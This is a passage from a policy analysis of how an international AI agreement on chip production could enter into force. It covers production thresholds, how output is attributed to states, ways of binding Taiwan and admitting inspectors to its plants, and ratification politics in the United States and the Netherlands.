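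The weights matter as much as the threshold. Under the 60/10/30 index, Taiwan and South Korea reach 81.6% and can start the agreement without the Netherlands, even though no new EUV plant can operate without Dutch machines. Negotiators would argue over the weights for that reason, and no economic formula would settle the dispute, because extra memory chips cannot make up for a missing lithography machine.

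Separate thresholds avoid this problem. The ship-recycling convention required both fleets and recycling yards, so no amount of Liberian shipping could make up for a lack of yards. For chips, the drafters could set a separate 80% threshold for each of fabrication, EUV machines and HBM if they wanted to prevent any producer from becoming a haven. If they only wanted to deny chips to outsiders, they could require nearly all of any one step. However, each additional threshold can create another veto, so Annex A should contain only steps that the agreement needs to control.

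### Whose production counts for which state

The veto table assigns production to the company's home state, as market research firms usually do. A treaty could instead assign it by the location of the plant or the origin of the plant's tools, and each choice changes which states can block the agreement.

| Plant | By location | By owner's home state | By origin of EUV machines |
|---|---|---|---|
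| TSMC in Arizona | United States | Taiwan | Netherlands |
| Intel in Ireland | Ireland | United States | Netherlands |
| Micron in Taiwan | Taiwan | United States | Netherlands, where the plant uses EUV |
| Micron in Japan | Japan | United States | Netherlands, where the plant uses EUV |

TSMC has been making advanced chips in Arizona since about the start of 2025. Suppose that, of every 100 leading-edge wafers, TSMC made 80 in Taiwan and 10 in Arizona, Intel made five in the United States, and Samsung made five in South Korea. The United States would have 5% of production if wafers were counted by the plant's owner and 15% if they were counted by its location. With a 90% threshold for fabrication, a 15% share would be enough for a veto.

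For HBM, the change has the opposite effect. If Micron made two-thirds of its HBM in Taiwan and one-third in Japan, its 18% share would count as 12% for Taiwan and 6% for Japan. At a 90% threshold, the United States would lose its veto and Taiwan would gain one, even though Micron's headquarters and patents had not moved.

Counting production by tool origin would attribute every wafer from an EUV plant to the Netherlands. It might also attribute the same wafer to the United States and Japan, whose firms make other essential machines, so the shares would add up to far more than 100%. A depositary could not apply one threshold to those shares. Tool origin is useful for deciding which states can restrict supplies, but it is a poor measure of where chips come from.

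The ship-recycling convention assigned recycling yards to states by location and ships by flag of registration. Counting ships by flag made Liberia and Panama indispensable, although foreign companies own most of the ships on their registers. Japan had only 2% of the fleet by this measure, but its shipowners control far more. The drafters used the flag because the flag state certifies the ship and has legal authority over it.

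The same reasoning favours attributing chips to the state where the plant is located. Under Article 29 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty normally binds each party across its whole territory, so the United States could admit inspectors to TSMC's Arizona plant without Taiwan's ratification, but Taiwan could not admit them there on its own. For lithography machines, the treaty could use the place of final assembly, which would attribute ASML's EUV machines to the Netherlands.

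Counting production by plant location leaves a gap, because a company can move staff, designs and spare parts from a plant in a party to one in a non-party, and the owner's home state may be the only government able to stop it. A stricter rule would count a plant towards the threshold only if the host state and the owner's home state had both ratified. TSMC's Arizona output would then count only after both Taiwan and the United States had joined. This rule would protect better against such transfers but would give more states a veto, and an ordinary duty on parties to control their companies' foreign operations might be enough.

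### Units, dates and certified data

The most practical unit for fabrication is probably wafers per month on production lines that use EUV. A treaty should avoid company labels such as "3 nm", which do not correspond to a physical dimension and differ between manufacturers. A count of finished AI chips would leave out a foundry that mainly serves phone customers but could switch to AI work later.

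HBM capacity could be counted in bits, since stacks differ in size and revenue depends on price. For EUV machines, the treaty would have to specify whether it counts those a state makes or those its plants use. Counting annual deliveries would make the Netherlands a required party, but counting installed machines would favour Taiwan.

Capacity and output can also differ when a plant is idle. The IMO's *Calculation of recycling capacity for meeting the entry-into-force conditions* (2009) dealt with this by taking each state's best year out of the previous ten. That rule would suit chips less well, because shares of world output taken from different years might add up to more than 100%, and long-closed plants would still count. Using the same year for every state, or an average of the last two or three years, would be safer.

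The choice of base year can move a veto from one state to another. In Tang's data, China's share of information technology exports rose from 2.1% in 1996 to 29.3% in 2011, while Japan's fell from 14.9% to 5.4%. A 90% test on exports would have made Japan a required party in 1996 and China in 2011. If Chinese HBM production grew past 10% of the world total before the agreement took effect, a 90% production test using current data would give China a veto, but a frozen list based on 2026 data would not.

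A depositary also needs figures it can use without investigating the industry. The IMO chose an annual publication by Lloyd's Register-Fairplay as its source for recycling volumes. The business had become IHS Maritime & Trade by 2021, and by 2023 the data came from S&P Global. A chip treaty that relied on a commercial source would therefore need to name a successor or specify who may choose one.

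Data on chip production would also be harder to find than data on shipping. Ships are large, registered and visible, whereas TSMC does not publish the monthly capacity of each process at each plant. Estimates by TrendForce, Counterpoint and Epoch are useful for analysis, but a government that lost a veto by two percentage points would dispute them. The OECD maps plants by location, but neither Taiwan nor China is a member, so both might object to the OECD certifying the figures.

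An independent auditor could examine company records under confidentiality rules and tell the depositary only whether the ratifying states had reached the threshold. The Chemical Weapons Convention already has an annex on protecting confidential information from industry. The auditor would also need the world total, which would be harder to establish because non-parties have no duty to disclose their records. Output in places such as China would still have to be estimated.

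Governments also need a way to challenge the figures. The 1958 seafarers' convention had one for exchange rates. If a currency had no official value at the International Monetary Fund, its government set the rate for calculating minimum wages. Other ratifying states then had six months to object, and an objection sent the matter to a committee. A chip treaty could use a similar procedure with a much shorter period, provided that an objection could not suspend entry into force indefinitely.

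Drafters can make disputed figures matter less by choosing thresholds that keep the share needed for a veto far from any state's actual share. Under an 80% threshold for HBM, a state with more than a 20% share could block the agreement. Micron has 18%, so a small change in the estimate, or a quarter of strong sales, could make the United States a required party. Under a 90% threshold, a veto would take just over 10%, and ordinary errors would not change whether the United States is required. Taiwan's share of fabrication is so large that even a ten-point error would not affect its veto.

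With a frozen list, the auditor would certify the figures only once, before signature, and every government would know the required parties before committing itself. A frozen list is therefore better for an agreement that governments expect to ratify within two or three years, since capacity in 2026 will still describe the industry reasonably well. If ratification took 14 years, as it did for ship recycling, the list could require states that no longer mattered and omit others with large new plants. A production test would then be safer, despite the arguments over data.

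## How Taiwan could be bound

Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, so an entry-into-force condition that counts only ratifications by states could exclude Taiwan, the largest maker of AI processors, even if its government wanted to join. None of the other four chip producers is among the about a dozen countries that have diplomatic relations with Taipei. An agreement that limits AI training may also need China as a party, but Beijing rejects any treaty that treats Taiwan as a state.

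The drafters therefore need a form of consent that commits the government in Taipei and allows inspectors into TSMC's plants, while letting every other party keep its own view of Taiwan's status. The Vienna Convention's rules cover only treaties between states, but Article 3 preserves the legal force of agreements with "other subjects of international law". Article 35 allows a state outside a treaty to accept an obligation under it in writing, if the parties intended that. Lawyers disagree about whether Taiwan is a state or some other kind of legal subject, but it could accept obligations in writing either way.

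### Resolution 2758 and the choice of depositary

In October 1971 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 2758, which recognised the representatives of the People's Republic of China as "the only legitimate representatives of China" at the UN. It expelled those of Chiang Kai-shek, whose Republic of China government had retreated to Taiwan in 1949. The resolution does not mention Taiwan. Beijing says the resolution settled that Taiwan is part of China and has no separate place in the UN system. Taipei and Washington say it decided only who occupies China's seat.

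Although the wording favours Taipei and Washington, UN practice favours Beijing. The UN's legal office treats Taiwan as a province of China without separate status, and the Secretary-General follows the General Assembly's practice when he decides who may join a treaty open to "all states". In 2009 Taiwan's legislature approved the two main UN human-rights covenants, which the Republic of China had signed in 1967, and its president signed the instruments of ratification. The UN Secretariat refused to accept them. In 2007 it had also rejected Taiwan's accession to the convention on discrimination against women.

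Taiwan then gave the covenants force in domestic law, and since 2013 it has invited independent foreign experts to Taipei to review its compliance. It applies the covenants but does not count as a party to them. The Secretary-General would probably also refuse Taiwan's ratification of an AI agreement, so the drafters should choose a different depositary, such as a government or the head of the agency that runs the inspections.

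### What Beijing, Taipei and Washington accept

Beijing holds that there is one China, that Taiwan is part of it, and that the People's Republic is its only legal government. It objects to agreements with Taipei that imply Taiwanese sovereignty, and it condemned a 2023 US–Taiwan trade agreement for that reason. But it sits beside Taiwanese delegations in the WTO, in APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, and in several fisheries commissions, where Taiwan uses other names. This tolerance also depends on politics. Taiwan attended the World Health Assembly as an observer from 2009 to 2016, mostly under a president whom Beijing found easier to deal with, and has not been invited since.

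Taiwan's government regards the Republic of China as a sovereign state that is not subordinate to Beijing. The two largest parties disagree about how to describe the relationship with the mainland, but both, when in government, have accepted titles such as "Chinese Taipei" in return for a seat in international organizations.

The United States has recognised the People's Republic as China's only legal government since 1979. Washington "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China without endorsing it, and supports Taiwan's membership of organisations that do not require statehood. It deals with Taipei under the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 through the American Institute in Taiwan, a private non-profit corporation that functions as an embassy. Taiwan's counterpart is the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office in Washington.

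### Joining as a customs territory or a fishing entity

Article XII of the WTO's founding agreement opens membership to any state or "separate customs territory possessing full autonomy in the conduct of its external commercial relations" and in the other matters the agreement covers. Taiwan applied in 1990 as the "Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu", a title that lists the islands its government administers without naming a country. It joined on 1 January 2002, three weeks after China, with the full rights and duties of a member.

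Taiwan was among the governments that launched the Information Technology Agreement in December 1996. The declaration behind the agreement was open to customs territories that were still negotiating their WTO membership. Taiwan joined the WTO five years later, but its exports had already helped to meet the agreement's condition that participants account for about 90% of world trade in the covered products.

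The Pacific tuna convention of 2000 goes further in separating obligations from status. Its Annex I allows a "fishing entity" whose vessels work in the area to agree to be bound by the convention's regime by delivering a written instrument to the depositary, New Zealand. The entity then takes part in the commission's decisions and has the same obligations as the parties. Disputes involving it go to binding arbitration if negotiation fails. Taiwan joined this way in late 2004, at about the same time as China.

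But Annex I allows a fishing entity to deliver its instrument only after the convention has entered into force, so the instrument cannot count toward entry into force. Inspection at sea is also less automatic than between two states, because the commission's boarding rules apply between a party and a fishing entity only after that party has notified the commission that it accepts this. A chip agreement could accept a similar written instrument from an entity that is not recognised as a state, but it would have to drop both limits.

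### Nuclear inspectors in Taiwan since 1971

The closest precedent for inspecting Taiwanese chip plants is the work of the international nuclear agency, the IAEA, on the island. Taiwan's government ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970. In December 1971, weeks after Resolution 2758, the IAEA, the Republic of China and the United States concluded a three-way agreement on safeguards, the inspections and accounting that check whether nuclear material stays in civilian use. The United States had supplied reactors and fuel and had its own right to inspect them, but in practice the IAEA took over those inspections. The IAEA soon stopped recognising the government in Taipei but continued to inspect, and its reports now list the island as "Taiwan, China". Beijing regards Taipei's treaty ratifications as void but has tolerated the inspections, both before and after it joined the IAEA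 in 1984.

The three-way design also put the United States behind the inspections, and it could threaten to withhold the fuel and protection Taiwan depended on. Inspections alone had not ended Taiwan's secret nuclear weapons programme. In 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear engineer defected to the United States with evidence of the programme, and the US government pressed Taiwan into closing its largest research reactor.

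An AI agency could sign a similar agreement with the two unofficial offices. The agreement would let inspectors into Taiwan's foundries, memory plants and packaging lines. The United States would have a reason to take part because those plants use American machines, software and chip designs. China could be a party to the main agreement without signing this one. Taiwan would want to keep Chinese nationals out of TSMC's plants, and the agreement could allow this by following IAEA practice, which lets governments refuse individual inspectors. It would need to limit refusals so that a government couldn't use them to keep every inspector out.

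### Bilateral agreements and parallel declarations

The two offices could also conclude an agreement without involving an international agency. They signed the 2023 trade agreement, which took effect 18 months later, and the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade of February 2026. The 2026 agreement already covers part of what an AI agreement would need. According to Taiwan's economics ministry, Taiwan agreed in it to keep advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and advanced computing items from reaching China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and to enforce its rules with criminal penalties.

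But Taipei would owe these duties only to Washington. The Netherlands could not complain if Taiwan broke them, and a US president could waive them in exchange for something else. China would also object to an AI agreement that gave the United States sole control over access to Taiwan's plants.

A parallel declaration would be easier to arrange. Taiwan would publish a declaration accepting the same obligations on the day the other governments deposited their ratifications. In the *Nuclear Tests* cases of 1974, the International Court of Justice held that France had bound itself through public statements that it would stop testing in the atmosphere. Taiwan could invoke the same principle, but the ruling concerned a recognised state, and no court would have clear jurisdiction over a complaint against Taiwan.

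Taiwan has something close to a parallel declaration in Pax Silica, the US-led chip alliance. Focus Taiwan, the English service of Taiwan's Central News Agency, reported that Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge, asked in December 2025 for room to hold "sensitive conversations" with Taiwan bilaterally. In a joint statement on 27 January 2026, Taipei and Washington agreed to "endorse the principles" of the Pax Silica declaration. According to Focus Taiwan, the statement left open whether Taiwan would ever sign the declaration. TAG24's *US declares Taiwan a "vital partner" as tensions simmer with China* lists Taiwan among five participants that had not signed. In *Taiwan and US Announce Moves To Boost Supply Chain Security*, the consultancy BowerGroupAsia interprets this status as deliberate.

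That status lets Taiwan take part in the meetings, but it creates no right to inspect a plant and would not count as a ratification. Pax Silica is also a poor model for an agreement with China, because Taiwan's Presidential Office linked the joint statement to building "non-red supply chains", meaning ones that do not depend on China.

### Taiwan's export-control law

If no international route works, Taiwan could apply the agreement's rules through domestic law alone. It could not join the Montreal Protocol but followed it this way, phasing out CFCs on the schedule for industrialised countries, largely to avoid trade restrictions.

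The main instrument for chips is the Foreign Trade Act. Article 13 lets the economics ministry list controlled goods and the destinations for which they need a permit. According to *AI晶片輸中管制加嚴*, an article on the Taiwanese news site UDN, unauthorised exports to a controlled destination are punishable by up to five years in prison, and those to other places by a fine of NT$60,000 to NT$3 million. The news site NOWnews reports that China is a controlled destination for only 12 types of chipmaking equipment, whereas the list for Iran and North Korea covers more than 10,000 products. The list for China does not include AI chips.

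In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to a list of companies that exporters need a permit to sell to. Experts cited in *Taiwan puts companies behind China's AI ambitions on export control list* (Liu, 2025) called the move largely symbolic, because US restrictions already applied to both companies. By November 2026 the list had more than 11,660 entries.

The government now plans to control the chips themselves. The economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said in an interview on 12 October 2026 that Taiwan would add AI servers and cutting-edge chips to its controlled list (The Straits Times, *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*). Shipping them to China without permission would then be a crime. Until then, prosecutors must charge suspected smugglers under other laws. Kung did not give a start date, and the ministry was still working on the rules at the time of a legislative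 hearing on 2 November. *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026) reports that the ministry intends to match the US foreign direct product rule, which requires US licences for certain foreign-made goods produced with American technology.

Lawmakers from the governing Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) want to write the controls into the act. According to UDN, their bill sets penalties of up to ten years in prison and fines of NT$5–10 million, and covers shipments that reach China through a third country. The ministry seems to prefer its existing powers. At the November hearing, the law professor Lin Chin-fu argued that the ministry could close the gap simply by expanding the list. He added that the list lacks 3A090, the US category for advanced AI chips, and that the act does not clearly cover software and technical knowledge.

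Lin had reason to doubt that the present fines would deter anyone. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms* converts the maximum fine to about $92,500, less than 0.004% of the $2.5 billion in servers that US prosecutors accuse three Supermicro employees of smuggling. Prison is the more serious threat, but lawyers at the hearing warned that many exporters cannot tell where a customer will resell their goods. They asked for a clear distinction between companies that knew about a diversion and companies that a buyer deceived. TSMC's three representatives did not speak at the hearing.

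The ministry can add to or shorten the list without a vote, so controls of this kind could take effect quickly, but other governments could not rely on them for long. Export controls also don't limit how many chips TSMC makes or give foreign inspectors a right of entry. Rules aimed at China would need rewriting if China joined the agreement. For an AI agreement, Taiwan would need a separate implementing law, like the one it has for the human-rights covenants.

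### Comparing the routes

| Route | Binding force | Access for inspectors | Acceptability to Beijing | Can it count toward entry into force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customs territory | Same as for a state party | As the agreement provides | Accepted at the WTO, after China had joined | Yes, if the text admits customs territories |
| Written instrument, as in the tuna convention | Strong | Good, if inspection is automatic | Accepted for fisheries | Only if the drafters drop the rule on timing |
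| Three-way inspection agreement | Strong towards the agency and the United States | Best | Tolerated for nuclear plants | Only if the main agreement refers to it |
| Agreement between the unofficial offices | Duties to the United States only | US inspectors, unless the text adds others | Poor | Only if the main agreement refers to it |
| Parallel declaration | Uncertain | None by itself | Fairly good if the wording is modest | Possible but risky |
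| Domestic law alone | Binds companies, but Taiwan can repeal it | Only if the law grants it | Good if the law does not single out China | Only through outside certification |

The judgements about Beijing are the least certain, because advanced chips matter more to it than fisheries and tariffs do. Combining several routes looks better than relying on one. Taiwan could join as a customs territory, sign a three-way agreement on inspections and pass an implementing law giving inspectors powers inside the plants. If Beijing rejected the customs-territory title, the inspection agreement could still operate.

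### A neutral clause

The following article would let Taiwan's consent count:

> A separate customs territory with full authority over production listed in Annex A may agree to be bound by this Agreement by delivering a written instrument to the depositary. That instrument counts as a ratification for entry into force, and the territory has the rights and obligations of a party. Each plant counts only towards the participant whose authorities can admit inspectors to it. Nothing done under this article affects any party's position on the legal status of a territory.

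The clause does not name Taiwan. A closed list would have to name it, and could use its WTO title, "Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu". Hong Kong is also a separate customs territory, but it would not qualify because it has no advanced chip plants.

The sentence about plants is needed because China might ratify and declare that its ratification covers Taiwan. Without that sentence, a depositary that accepted the declaration could apply a production test and credit China with the roughly 90% of leading-edge fabrication that takes place in Taiwan. The agreement might then meet its fabrication threshold even though no inspector could enter a Taiwanese foundry.

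Beijing may object more to Taiwan's power as a required party than to its title. Taiwan could stop a treaty with China from entering into force, a power it does not have in the WTO or the tuna commission. China and Taiwan could deposit their instruments on the same day, so that neither appeared to be waiting for the other, but Taiwan would still have a veto.

If that proved unacceptable, the drafters could base entry into force on access instead of consent. The agreement would take effect once its inspection agency certified that it could enter plants with at least 90% of leading-edge capacity. Taiwan would still be indispensable, but the condition would not refer to any Taiwanese legal act. The agency would have to start work provisionally before the agreement entered into force, and Taiwan could withdraw access more easily than it could withdraw from a treaty.

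### Approval in Taipei

Any international commitment by Taiwan would probably need approval from its parliament, the Legislative Yuan, which the opposition Kuomintang (KMT) and the smaller Taiwan People's Party control together. The Agreement on Reciprocal Trade shows how approval can stall. After it was signed on 12 February 2026, both opposition parties promised strict scrutiny, and the Taiwan People's Party complained that the cabinet had not briefed the legislature at any stage of the talks, as Wang (2026) reports in *Opposition parties vow strict review of Taiwan-U.S. trade deal*.

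Committee review was originally expected within a month of the signing, according to *Legislature may start trade pact review on March 12* (Chung and Ho, 2026). The article's sources thought the opposition would approve the text and attach non-binding resolutions, partly because the United States had just raised tariffs on South Korea after its parliament was slow to approve a similar deal. If the legislature amends or rejects a signed treaty, the Conclusion of Treaties Act sends it back to the responsible ministry, and the government may have to renegotiate. Renegotiating an AI agreement would be much harder, because dozens of governments might have to accept Taiwan's changes.

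The review did not begin in March because the cabinet had not submitted the agreement. The US Supreme Court had struck down the tariffs on which the deal rested, and by early March the cabinet was waiting for Washington to clarify the agreement's status, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan-U.S. trade deal still awaiting U.S. notification* (2026). The United States then opened new trade investigations to replace the tariffs. People News' *美301產能過剩調查台灣列最低級別* (2026) reports that on 26 November the vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, still planned to submit the agreement only after the last investigation ended, which she expected in January or February 2027. By then almost a year will have passed since the signing. The cabinet can evidently hold a treaty back for as long as the other side's terms look unsettled, and it might do the same with an AI agreement if it doubted that the other chip producers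 would ratify.

If the opposition passed its own version of an implementing law for AI inspections, the premier could also block it by refusing to countersign it. In August 2026 Premier Cho Jung-tai refused to countersign a law on children's savings accounts that the opposition had passed, saying it violated constitutional principles, according to Focus Taiwan's *Premier Cho declines to countersign child savings legislation* (2026). The agreement should therefore require the implementing law to be in force before Taiwan's instrument counts.

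Chip technology is already a partisan issue in Taiwan. The KMT has proposed a "chip national security" law that would bar companies from transferring the most advanced technology to any other country without the legislature's consent. Kung replied that strict limits could drive research abroad, UDN reports. Lawmakers who want a vote on technology transfers would probably also want one on letting foreign inspectors see TSMC's processes. Strong confidentiality rules might win over members of both parties.

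Elections could change these calculations before an agreement is ready. In the local elections of November 2026, the KMT won 11 of 22 cities and counties, and the DPP won 10, double its own total four years earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Taiwan's ruling party secures decade-best result in local polls, opposition retains Taipei* (2026). Taiwan elects a president and a new legislature in 2028. A KMT president might find it easier to agree with Beijing on a title. A government from either side would be able to pass the implementing law more easily if it had its own legislative majority.

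### If control of the island changed

China might gain control of Taiwan by force or through a political settlement. Under the usual rule of state succession, when territory passes from one state to another, the new state's treaties replace the old state's there. Beijing would say that no territory had changed hands, because it already considers Taiwan part of China. On either view, Taiwan's instrument might no longer bind whoever ran the chip plants. China's own obligations would cover the plants if it were a party to the agreement, but otherwise the agreement would immediately stop covering most of the world's leading-edge chipmaking capacity.

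The agreement could provide that if inspectors cannot enter a listed plant for 14 days, for any reason, the other parties must stop supplying it with machines, servicing, memory and materials until inspectors can return. The same rule would apply to an Intel plant in Arizona. A peaceful change of control that left inspectors in place would not trigger it. Loss of access is easier to establish than invasion, because the parties might argue about whether a blockade or a disputed settlement counted as one. Beijing would also not accept a clause that named invasion as the trigger.

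The plants would keep running at first under a supply ban. If Micron made two-thirds of its HBM in Taiwan, its plants there could supply memory for roughly 3 million H100-equivalents a year at 2026 volumes, about three times China's estimated output. But production that needs EUV might stop quickly, because ASML could disable its machines in Taiwan remotely, according to a 2024 Bloomberg report.

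The agreement should stay in force if control of Taiwan's chip plants changes, because the other parties would need its inspections and trade rules more than before. But Taiwan's vote should lapse rather than pass to whoever controls the plants, so that no government could gain voting power by seizing them. The parties would also have to review their own production limits, which would rest on the assumption that Taiwan's output was under inspection. If control changed after Taiwan had delivered its instrument but before the agreement entered into force, the depositary should stop counting the instrument until inspectors had confirmed their access.

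The new authorities could still accept the obligations in writing. When Hong Kong returned to China in 1997, Beijing notified the UN that more than 200 treaties would continue to apply there, including many that China itself had not joined. That handover was negotiated and prepared over years, so it is a useful model for a settlement but a much weaker one for a war.

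## Ratification in the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea

The other four chip producers can ratify treaties as states, so the remaining questions are how each approves treaties and whether its politicians would want to approve an AI agreement. All four have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened a strategic industry to foreign inspectors, as an AI agreement might.

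| State | Signed | Ratified | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1968 | March 1970 | 1 year 8 months |
| Netherlands | August 1968 | May 1975 | 6 years 8 months |
| South Korea | July 1968 | April 1975 | 6 years 9 months |
| Japan | February 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 4 months |

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in March 1970 because it needed ratification by only the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 other states. If it had required ratification by all four chip producers, it would have entered into force more than six years later. The time the United States took to ratify is a poor guide to an AI agreement, because the treaty exempts nuclear-weapon states from compulsory inspections, while an AI agreement would have to cover American chip plants.

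### Three legal routes in the United States

The United States joins international agreements either by treaty or by executive agreement, as Mulligan explains in *International Law and Agreements* (2023). Under US law, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 are present. The president, not the Senate, then decides whether to ratify it.

A congressional-executive agreement rests on an ordinary statute. It needs a simple majority in each house, but senators can hold up most bills unless 60 of them vote to end debate. Congress has sometimes promised trade agreements a quick vote without the 60-vote requirement, but the law that did so lapsed in 2021. A sole executive agreement rests on the president's own powers and needs no vote in Congress.

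A depositary could accept consent given by any of these routes. Under Article 46 of the Vienna Convention, a state cannot claim that its consent was invalid because it broke its own rules for giving consent, unless the violation was obvious and concerned a rule of fundamental importance.

American presidents have usually sent arms control agreements to the Senate as treaties. The main exception is the 1972 interim agreement with the Soviet Union on strategic missiles, which both houses of Congress approved by joint resolution. A 1961 law lets the government accept militarily significant limits on American armaments only by treaty or with Congress's authorisation. Lawyers could argue about whether AI chips are armaments, but a president who wanted the agreement to last would be wise to seek Congress's approval anyway.

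A sole executive agreement is easy to reverse. President Obama used one to join the Paris climate agreement in 2016, President Trump withdrew, President Biden rejoined and Trump withdrew again. Such an agreement would also do little to help inspectors inside the United States, because the president would probably need a new statute to make private companies open their factories and data centres to a foreign agency. Existing export-control law only lets him restrict chip sales abroad.

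The treaty route may also need such a statute. Courts apply an agreement as domestic law only if it is self-executing or if legislation implements it, according to the American Society of International Law's guide *International Agreements and U.S. Law*. Congress can also override an agreement later, although the United States would then breach its obligations to the other parties. Congress passed the implementing law for the Chemical Weapons Convention 18 months after ratification. If an AI agreement counted American ratification before such a law existed, it could enter into force without any access to American plants.

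### The test-ban vote of 1999 and the new Senate

President Clinton signed the nuclear test-ban treaty in September 1996 and sent it to the Senate a year later. Jesse Helms, the Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to consider it until the administration submitted two unrelated agreements, one on missile defence and one on climate change. According to the Arms Control Association, the deadlock lasted almost two years. In July 1999 all 45 Democratic senators called for hearings, and the Republican leadership then scheduled a vote at short notice.

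The Senate's debate on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty lasted 13 days, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. Leaders of both parties tried to postpone the vote, probably until 2001, but the talks collapsed on the last day. The treaty received 48 votes, with 51 against and one senator voting "present". Only four Republicans supported it, according to USIS Washington File's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999). The Senate has not voted on it since.

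The Senate that meets in January 2027 will be more favourable to an AI agreement than the present one. Democrats will have a 56–44 majority (Hürriyet Daily News, *Alaska Democrat flips US Senate seat in tight race*). Alaska certified the last of the Senate results on 23 November, and candidates had until 3 December to contest it in court. Gooding (2026), in *Mary Peltola's Alaska senate election result Is certified*, thought the winner's lead of 12,521 votes would make a challenge difficult.

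If all 56 non-Republican senators voted for a treaty, it would still need 11 of the 44 Republicans. Thirteen Republicans voted for New START, the nuclear arms treaty with Russia, in 2010, so 11 is possible. A congressional-executive agreement would need only four Republicans to end debate. It would also have to pass the House, which Democrats were projected to win, according to BolNews' *Democrats win control of US Senate, flipping chamber from GOP* (2026).

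In September 2026, 17 Democratic senators, just over a third of the party's total, urged Trump to seek an agreement with China on testing AI models, with technical ways to check compliance, and to consider a mutual pause in development. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) also reports that Chuck Schumer, the party's Senate leader, was separately seeking tighter limits on Chinese access to American chips and chipmaking tools. A senator can support both an agreement and tighter limits, but an agreement that China joined would probably have to relax some of those limits.

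Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a U.S. ban on superintelligence with prison terms of up to 20 years, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S.* (2026). The bill shows that strict limits have sponsors in both houses, but it is weak evidence of how a majority would vote.

Nvidia, the cloud companies and the AI developers have the most to lose from a cap on training. Intel, Micron and the makers of chip tools would lose sales if the agreement stopped new factories, and their plants give senators from states such as Arizona, Oregon and Idaho a reason to oppose it. Public opinion might favour ratification. Voters from both parties opposed unrestricted growth in data centres at the midterms, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Their complaints are mostly about noise and pollution,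 so they may support limits on construction more readily than foreign inspections.

### What the Trump administration says about AI limits

Democrats control the Senate committees, so a chairman is unlikely to block an AI treaty as Jesse Helms blocked the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The president is now the larger obstacle, because the Senate cannot vote on a treaty he does not submit.

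On 19 November 2026, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation," and promised not to let anyone "control or stifle" AI, according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). But the next day he announced that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ reports that he gave no details of their content or timing. He also said he would keep pushing for data centres in the United States.

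Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, and that this would not affect the competition for AI supremacy (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Before the summit, he had said the two sides would discuss how to warn each other of safety problems and share methods of testing advanced systems (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026).

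None of these steps limits training or chip production. They suggest that the administration accepts narrow arrangements between two leaders but objects to an international body with authority over American companies. If so, a sole executive agreement with China is plausible before Trump's term ends in January 2029, but a treaty requiring inspections of Intel's plants is not. A serious accident could change the administration's position, since Trump has already moved from rejecting guardrails to announcing some.

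### Dutch approval under a minority government

Article 91 of the Dutch constitution forbids the government to bind the Kingdom to a treaty without the approval of both chambers of parliament. Approval is tacit if nobody objects within 30 days of parliament receiving the text. But either chamber, or a fifth of its members (30 in the lower house or 15 in the Senate), can demand a full bill, so an AI agreement would almost certainly need one. The Council of State, which advises on legislation, first gives an opinion on the bill. The Senate votes last and can reject the bill but not amend it.

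Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten's centre and centre-right coalition of D66, VVD and CDA has 66 of the 150 seats in the lower house and needs opposition votes in both chambers (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Jetten cabinet survives crisis as coalition agrees to carry on*). The coalition nearly broke up in November 2026, after D66 and CDA made a deal on the 2027 tax plan with two opposition parties, the left-wing PRO and the pan-European Volt. The VVD voted against its own cabinet's plan, which passed with 76 votes, the smallest possible majority.

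The Dutch coalition has promised to decide sooner which opposition parties it will work with. Opposition leaders doubted much would change, according to Metro's *Kamer heeft weinig vertrouwen in nieuwe afspraken kabinet-Jetten* (2026). PRO's leader, Jesse Klaver, complained that the cabinet had still not chosen between partners on the left and the right.

If all three Dutch coalition parties (D66, CDA and VVD) supported an AI agreement, it would still need ten opposition votes in the lower house. PRO could supply all ten, since it won 20 seats under its former name in the 2025 election. If the VVD opposed the agreement to protect the chip industry, D66, CDA and PRO would be about a dozen votes short. The Senate is harder to predict because voters will elect new provincial councils in March 2027, and those councils will choose a new Senate in May.

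If the Dutch cabinet fell, the lower house could postpone the bill until a new government took office. The wait could be long, since the government that took office in January 2022 needed 299 days to form. Parliament now has 17 groups, and most parties oppose new elections because they fear another standstill (Deutschlandfunk's *Ministerpräsident Jetten will Zerfall seiner Regierung abwenden* (2026)).

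Dutch politicians would judge the agreement largely by its effect on ASML. In 2024 the government committed €2.5 billion to housing, transport, training and power supply around Eindhoven, mainly to keep the company from expanding abroad. In June 2026 the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, travelled to Washington to lobby against the MATCH Act, the US bill aimed at ASML's DUV business in China (IO+, *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row*, 2026). An AI agreement that stopped new leading-edge plants would cost ASML far more than that bill, because TSMC, Samsung and the memory makers would buy fewer EUV machines. If the agreement only required tracking machines and counting chips, ASML would lose little and could gain from rules that also bound its Japanese rivals.

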